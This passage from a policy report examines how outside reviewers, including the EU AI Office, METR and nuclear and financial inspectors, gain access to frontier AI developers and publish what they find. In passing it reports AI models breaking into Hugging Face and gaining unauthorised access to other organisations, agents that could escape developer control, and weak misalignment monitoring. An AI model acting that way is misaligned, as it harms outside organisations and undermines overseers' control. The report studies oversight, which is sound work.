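- Under Article 91 it can demand documents and information, such as technical documentation and summaries of training data.
- Under Article 92 it can evaluate a model if the information is insufficient or if its panel of scientific advisers raises an alert.
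- Under Article 93 it can require the developer to comply with the law or reduce a risk and, in the most extreme case, to withdraw the model from the EU market.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) describes how an evaluation works. The Commission sets a deadline and specifies the access it wants, which may include source code, model weights, hosting infrastructure, and everything the developer's own employees can use. It can also require the developer to switch off logs that would show what the evaluators were doing. The access can go further in one respect than METR's at Anthropic, which usually excludes the models' architecture.

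The Commission can also send outside experts. It must consider whether they share owners, managers or staff with the developer, and whether they have had contracts with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. The developer under review may object to an expert but cannot choose one. Some experts may come from the AI Office's scientific panel, which has at most three members of any one nationality, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*. A team from this panel would be about as international as an OSART mission.

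The regulation covers access to the model and its infrastructure, which might let the experts see everything on an employee's screen. It does not give them a right to enter an office in San Francisco or question the engineers there.

In July 2026, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus made the AI Office the only supervisor of certain AI systems built on general-purpose models. In the Commission's proposal, as Christoph describes it, these were systems whose developer also made the underlying model. A chatbot that runs on its developer's own model would fit that description. For the systems it supervises, the office can carry out inspections, appoint external experts and impose periodic penalties, according to *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* by the Portuguese law firm Abreu Advogados. Inspectors examining a company's chatbot might therefore see some company practices that an evaluation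 of the model would miss, at least at offices inside the EU.

### What the EU could charge

The maximum fine is 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* points out that refusing a request for information can bring a fine by itself. Christoph gives a lower limit of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million for refusing information or access, but Article 101 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, lists both refusals under the 3% limit.

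Christoph calculates that a fine of 3% of turnover would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. Alphabet reports its sales in Europe together with those in the Middle East and Africa, and the three regions brought in about 29% of its revenue in 2024. The maximum fine would therefore equal roughly a tenth of its annual sales there. Alphabet could pay this and would still have good reason to stay.

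The less of its revenue a developer earns in the EU, the larger the maximum fine is relative to its EU sales. If a developer earned a fifth of its revenue there, the maximum fine would be 15% of its annual EU sales. At a tenth, it would be 30%, probably more than the company's yearly profit there. Such a developer might prefer to leave the EU, and European customers would lose the model without anyone having reviewed it.

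The Commission would also need time to impose a fine. It has to send the developer its preliminary findings, allow at least 21 days for a reply and give the developer's lawyers access to the file. Interim measures are faster. If the Commission sees an urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence of an infringement, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. For a developer that replaces its main model every few months, a short ban could cost more than a fine two years later.

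Some developers under investigation may prefer to settle. They can offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk, and the Commission can make those commitments legally binding. A developer could, for example, promise to admit an international review team and fix the faults the team finds. The EU would then get a full safety review that it has no direct power to order.

### Enforcement so far

The AI Office's first choice is technical discussions with developers, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. It still sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI companies in the EU, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of the most advanced models received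 extra questions.

The office was looking into the summer's accidents, in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three other organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. The requests to developers cover external evaluation, monitoring of how people use the models, and security, including whether models run in environments they cannot escape.

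Both companies have replied. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission was still assessing their answers on 6 December and that formal investigations could open before the end of the month. The legal demand has at least led to another round of answers, after voluntary cooperation produced too little.

The companies may have a good defence. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. Some lawyers think it does not, because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. But Article 55 requires developers of the most advanced models to deal with systemic risks that stem from their "development" as well as their sale or use. If the exemption applies, the EU will have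 little leverage over the internal models that worry reviewers most.

The office also has few people for this work. Before the office's enforcement powers took effect, only 40 of its 140 staff dealt with AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

The home government can push back too. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules hurt American companies. That December, after a two-year case, the Commission fined Musk's social network X €120 million under another EU law, the Digital Services Act, partly for obstructing researchers' access to data. Within weeks the US State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had championed the law, from entering the country. A fine on OpenAI or Anthropic over a refused evaluation would probably provoke a stronger reaction, and the Commission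 has to weigh that before it acts.

### American inspectors and Chinese auditors

The United States once faced the same problem when it wanted to inspect private firms in China and the Chinese government would not let it.

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The law created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the firms that audit companies on American stock exchanges. Foreign auditors also had to register and accept inspections. More than 50 jurisdictions allowed the inspections, but China obstructed them for more than a decade.

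Chinese audit firms could not solve this themselves, because their government treated audit papers as potential state secrets. In 2015 the Chinese affiliates of the four largest accounting networks each paid the SEC $500,000 to settle a case about documents they had refused to hand over because, they argued, Chinese law left them no choice. The penalty did not change the government's position, and a law that took effect in 2020 barred firms from giving such documents to foreign regulators without official approval.

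In April 2020 Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed in New York, disclosed that it had invented about $300 million of sales. Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act that December. Under the act, the SEC would ban trading in a company's shares if a foreign government blocked inspections of its auditor for three years in a row. The penalty fell on the auditors' clients, and through them on a government that wanted those companies to raise money abroad. About 200 companies based in China risked delisting, according to the National Law Review.

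The PCAOB formally found in 2021 that China was obstructing its inspections, which started the three-year period. On 26 August 2022, the PCAOB signed an agreement with China's securities regulator and finance ministry. According to the PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022), its inspectors alone would choose which firms and audits to examine, and they could see complete audit papers, keep what they needed, and interview anyone involved.

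More than 30 PCAOB employees then spent nine weeks in Hong Kong inspecting KPMG Huazhen, a mainland firm, and PricewaterhouseCoopers in Hong Kong. They deliberately chose the kinds of audit that China had previously withheld, including those of large state-owned companies. The PCAOB reported that it received every document it asked for, unredacted and on time. In December it withdrew its finding against China.

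The inspectors found serious faults in all four of the audits they checked at KPMG Huazhen and in three of the four at PricewaterhouseCoopers. In each of these audits, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its work. The PCAOB said such results were typical of first inspections elsewhere. It gives firms a year to fix weaknesses in their quality controls and publishes the weaknesses only if the firms don't fix them in time. Meanwhile, Congress had shortened the time before delisting from three years to two, which made any new obstruction riskier.

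The delisting threat had secured only access to the audit firms. Gary Gensler, then chair of the SEC, noted that the December decision concerned this access, not the quality of the firms' audits. A company could keep its listing even if its auditor had done poor work, and the PCAOB had to use its ordinary powers to get the faults corrected.

### Overcoming a home government's veto

China had refused for more than a decade, but it signed an agreement 20 months after Congress passed the delisting law. A home government can drop its veto when refusing threatens something it values. Fining the auditors had not worked, because they could not change Chinese policy. A sponsor that wants to review an American developer against Washington's wishes would likewise have to pressure Washington, and fining the developer might not be enough.

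China kept part of its veto, because its regulator handed over the documents and arranged for witnesses to appear, and the inspections still depended on its cooperation. Five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, chose to leave instead, announcing two weeks before the agreement that they would delist from New York.

The comparison with AI is weakest on bargaining power. Chinese companies wanted American capital and had few equally good alternatives. A European government that bans an American model also takes it away from its own hospitals and software companies, which often have no equally capable European alternative. The US government could then respond with tariffs or export controls, whereas China had no comparable leverage over American stock exchanges. Only the United States has this kind of bargaining power over most frontier developers, and it is their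 home government.

The PCAOB could also compare each audit with detailed, established standards, which AI reviewers lack. It could wait for access because audit papers mostly describe the past and are still useful to inspectors after a year. A delisting deadline of two or three years would be far too slow for AI.

### Entry, candour and correction

A sponsor needs to get into the company, hear the truth from its staff and see that the company fixes what is wrong. Penalties help most with getting in. They can also help get problems fixed if the sponsor, or a regulator working with it, can check the company again and act on the results. INPO had access to the Peach Bottom nuclear plant for years, but the decisive changes came after the NRC had shut the reactors.

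Candour is harder to enforce. The PCAOB could take testimony from auditors, but an engineer can answer every question truthfully and still leave out a weakness nobody asked about. Homewood and colleagues list self-censorship by employees among the practical obstacles to reviews. Large fines may increase self-censorship, because lawyers will want to check everything staff tell the reviewers. The AI Office's whistleblower tool gives employees another way to report concerns, though probably few will use it.

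Sponsors could reduce the conflict by punishing refusal heavily and being more lenient about faults a company admits. The PCAOB does something close to this by giving firms a year to fix their quality controls in private. A sponsor of AI reviews could set a shorter period for most weaknesses and require a company to deal with immediate dangers before it releases a model.

The table compares the five sponsors on this basis. It groups the AI Office with the AI safety institutes because the Office evaluates models, although its legal powers make it an exception.

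| Sponsor | Leverage it holds | Leverage it could borrow | Entry | Candour | Correction of faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Control over its own staff and releases | Pressure from customers, investors and the press | Yes, until it withdraws the invitation | Good, if managers support the review | Only if managers agree |
| Industry body | Expulsion and embarrassment before peers | Insurance terms, customers' contracts, a regulator's powers | Members only | Good, if reports stay private | Weak without a regulator |
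| Home government | Export controls and contracts; release permits if the law provides them | Little that it lacks | Yes, with a suitable law or strong informal pressure | Uncertain, because staff may fear penalties | Strong, if it is willing to delay a release |
| AI safety institute | Useful technical findings; for the EU's AI Office, also fines and market bans | Its own government's market and contracts | While the developer and its home government agree; the AI Office can penalise refusal | Fairly good in voluntary work | Recommendations only, except for the AI Office |
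| Treaty secretariat | A public finding that a member broke its promise | Members' laws, markets and chip exports | In member states that have passed the necessary laws | Uncertain | Only if members act on its findings |

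## Which developers go unreviewed, and what outsiders learn

Few sponsors can have a company reviewed without its consent, so a system of invitations mostly covers companies that volunteer. Voluntary international reviews of nuclear operators and financial regulators have both run long enough to show which ones stay out.

### Where OSART missions have gone

The first OSART team visited the Kori plant in South Korea in August 1983. By the programme's 40th anniversary, the IAEA had completed 218 missions in 37 countries, according to its *40 Years of OSART*. About 30 countries run nuclear plants today, so most of them have probably asked for a mission, even allowing for hosts that have since closed their plants.

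The missions are spread less evenly across plants. In June 2013 the IAEA counted 174 missions at 103 sites, so about four in ten had gone to a site that had already hosted one. Over the following decade it carried out 44 more missions but reached only three new countries.

France, with more than 50 reactors, invites an IAEA team in most years. The United States has the world's largest fleet but hosted only three missions in the 2010s, at Seabrook, Clinton and Sequoyah. At that rate, IAEA teams would need more than 150 years to visit every American plant once. India had 20 reactors when it hosted its first mission, at the Rajasthan plant in 2012. World Nuclear News reported that Greg Rzentkowski, then the IAEA's director of nuclear installation safety, encouraged every state with nuclear plants to use the service, "in particular those that have not hosted a mission in recent years".

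A fleet with few reviews is not necessarily dangerous, and the NRC and INPO inspect American plants. But when reviews depend on invitations, a plant that later has a serious accident may never have been reviewed. In 1992 an OSART team visited Fukushima Daini in Japan. No team had visited Fukushima Daiichi, a few miles up the coast, before three of its reactors melted down in 2011. A mission might not have prevented the accident, because OSART teams do not review reactor design and the plant's main weakness was its protection against flooding.

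### How the IMF made its reviews compulsory

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank started the Financial Sector Assessment Program in 1999, after the Asian financial crisis. Visiting teams assess whether a country's banks could survive a severe shock and how well its officials supervise them. At first, reviews were voluntary. Most IMF members volunteered within a decade, but the United States and China had not completed a review when the American mortgage market set off the 2008 financial crisis.

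That November, the G20 leaders promised that all their countries would undergo a stability assessment. The United States finished its first in July 2010. China's was still under way that September, when the IMF's board made regular assessments compulsory for 25 jurisdictions with important financial systems. The board raised the number to 29 in 2013 and to 47 in 2021. Of those 47, 32 must have an assessment every five years and the other 15 every ten.

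The IMF chose the jurisdictions by the size of their financial systems and their links to others, so a place on the list did not imply that anyone suspected a problem. A sponsor of AI reviews could similarly choose companies by computing power or number of users, but it would find it harder than the IMF did to make the reviews compulsory. IMF members already had a treaty duty to consult the organisation about their economies, and the board attached the new assessments to that duty. Frontier developers have no comparable international obligation, and it took a global crisis for the IMF to make its assessments compulsory.

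### Which AI developers have let reviewers in

Among the leading AI developers, access ranges from a standing team of outsiders to no known review at all.

| Developer | Deepest known outside review | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A METR team with continuing, employee-like access | Anthropic makes the final decision on redactions |
| OpenAI | Visits by METR and Redwood Research lasting days or weeks | No standing team yet, despite a promise |
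| Google and Meta | METR's pilot review of early 2026 | No known long stay by evaluators inside the company |
| Microsoft and xAI | Agreements that let CAISI test their models | No known outside review of their internal safety practices |
| Mistral (France) | None known inside the company | Outsiders can test the models it publishes, but not its practices |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI (China) | Their own government's assessments | No known review by foreigners inside the company |

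METR's pilot covered more developers than any other review that went beyond finished models. Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, METR examined the risk that AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could escape their developers' control. No Chinese company took part. The gap in coverage among American companies may narrow by the end of December, the administration's deadline for hiring auditors. Meta and xAI signed the White House accord, but Microsoft did not.

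The pattern partly fits the expectation that companies with good practices volunteer first. Anthropic has long presented itself as unusually careful and has admitted outsiders for longer than its competitors. An accident can also lead a company to admit outsiders, as happened at OpenAI in July.

Once a company publishes a model's weights, outsiders can test the model without permission, as CAISI did with DeepSeek's, but the company cannot recall weights that people have copied. A review before publication is much more useful than one afterwards, and it needs the developer's consent. Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu were among 16 companies that signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024. The companies agreed to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", so each can decide that none is needed.

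A company that welcomes reviewers can still leave large areas unexamined. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic disclosed that it had left the filters that block help with biological weapons switched off for contractors' conversations with its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the lapse lasted eleven months. METR's October review of the same risk report covered only the section on misalignment, the risk that models pursue aims their makers did not intend.

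### Who may release the findings

The host country controls the release of an OSART report, because it can ask the IAEA to keep the report restricted after the first 90 days. The plant's owner can ask its government to object but cannot block publication on its own. Once the restriction ends, the IAEA adds the findings to a database covering all its missions, so that other operators can check their own plants for the same faults.

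Outsiders can usually find out that an IAEA mission took place even if they never see the report. The agency's *Peer Review and Advisory Services Calendar* lists missions by place and date, including 2025 visits to Novovoronezh in Russia and San'ao in China. There is no comparable public calendar for reviews of AI developers. When Anthropic decided not to submit Mythos 5.1 to the British institute, the public found out from the press.

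The IMF similarly needs a country's consent to publish its assessment, even when the review is compulsory. It expects countries to agree to publication, but a government can ask it to remove information that might disturb the markets.

In most reviews of AI developers, the company has the same power that the host country has in an OSART mission. The company can usually also allow the reviewers' conclusion to be published while removing the evidence for it. Several examples from METR's work in 2026 show how much this changes what readers learn.

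### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In the August report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases this rating on several claims, including that the company's models probably do not have strong abilities they can hide, that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour would be very unlikely to go unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from less pervasive misalignment.

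Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, without the access that METR's embedded team received that month, and described their review as relatively lightweight.

Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. But they thought the report was far from adequate to rule out misalignment with confidence, and they doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

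The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. These led Jurkovic and colleagues to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report might have reached the same verdict on the overall risk but trusted the monitoring too much. That mistake would matter more with each new model, because the reviewers were reassured mainly by limited capabilities.

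A second review found a similar difference between the two versions. The public report stated that AI had sped up Anthropic's research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from July's models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The public wording was defensible, but it gave readers little idea of how close the estimate was to two.

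METR has found some ways to make secrecy less harmful. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) used four criteria to assess Anthropic's plan to withhold five passages. Readers could then at least learn whether an outsider thought the secrecy was reasonable. In its November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

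Publishing a review can also reveal a correction. In May, METR (2026) published a review concluding that Anthropic's February report had not adequately supported its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic planned changes, and METR released an updated review alongside the original, with an appendix on the differences. A private exchange might have led to the same changes, but readers would not have known that the February report was inadequate.

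### METR's investigation at OpenAI

According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the main model behind July's break-in at Hugging Face was an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release. Pre-release tests would therefore never have examined it.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an investigation at OpenAI's offices by two METR employees and a Redwood Research employee under contract to METR. The team had seven questions to answer about a period that OpenAI had chosen. The scope excluded earlier incidents during training, OpenAI's own investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat, though a nuclear review team would normally want to look at how an operator learns from its accidents.

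Within those limits, OpenAI was generous. It shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, including the models' raw reasoning, and allowed two extra visits. On the last visit, the investigators discovered that they had misunderstood a name that recurred in the agents' messages. If they had made only the original two-day visit, their report would have included the mistake.

The investigators still had less access than METR thinks such an investigation needs. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. At OpenAI, they could not run the main model themselves.

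METR took no fee, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, to analyse transcripts too long for three people to read. Although this use was for the investigation and was not income, an evaluator that needs so much computing from the company it is reviewing is not fully independent of it.

METR also acknowledged that it depends on good relationships with AI companies, and that its staff knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting investigators after future accidents. This concern affected some of their choices about drafting and redactions, although they stood by their conclusions. A government inspector would have less reason to worry about future invitations.

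OpenAI agreed in advance that METR could publish the general scope and terms of the work, but OpenAI could redact anything else that was not already public. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the models' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so METR paraphrased some of the rest. OpenAI also suggested changes to emphasis and tone, and METR made some edits in response. METR stated that the report disclosed every redaction important to its conclusions. Readers could therefore judge the terms of the investigation but could not check all of the evidence.

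### Candour against publication

Private reviews have advantages. An engineer may admit more to a reviewer if the admission will not turn up in a lawsuit, which is partly why nuclear operators keep their peer reviews confidential. Companies may also invite more reviewers if they do not expect bad publicity.

AI developers also worry about helping competitors speed up. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the November redactions on these grounds but conceded that they made METR's work harder to check. His argument has some force if the concern is that AI is advancing too fast. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and outsiders cannot tell which motive was behind a particular redaction.

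Some benefits of a review do not depend on publication. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. While gathering transcripts for METR in August, it discovered a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Preparing for METR's review had exposed the gap before METR reported anything, much as a nuclear plant may find faults during the self-assessment before an OSART mission.

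Secrecy does more harm in AI than in nuclear power, however. NRC staff read the Seabrook report in draft and could have acted on it even if the public had never seen it. No American agency has a general duty to read METR's unredacted findings, and foreign governments normally receive only the published version. Customers and legislators therefore have to do some of a nuclear regulator's work, and they need evidence to do it.

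Publication also seems less likely to drive companies away than feared. The NRC published the critical Seabrook report, and Exelon still let a team into its Clinton plant three years later. Anthropic gave METR more access after METR publicly criticised Anthropic's February report. Both examples involve willing hosts, so they cannot show how a more nervous company would react.

AI reviewers could reduce the conflict by separating restricted notes from a report that can become public, as the IAEA does. They could keep employees' names, interview notes and training methods private, and publish the scope, terms, findings and company's response. This would go further than METR's terms at OpenAI and be closer to what the AI Evaluator Forum asked for in September. METR belongs to the Forum (The News International, *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access*, 2026), so it has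 accepted weaker terms than it recommends.

That division would not help with findings whose evidence is a trade secret. In those cases, a second reviewer could read the unredacted report and state publicly whether the evidence supports the conclusions. A foreign safety institute would be a good choice, because its own government would have more reason to believe its assessment. But under American export rules, the developer might need the US government's permission to send the institute a copy.
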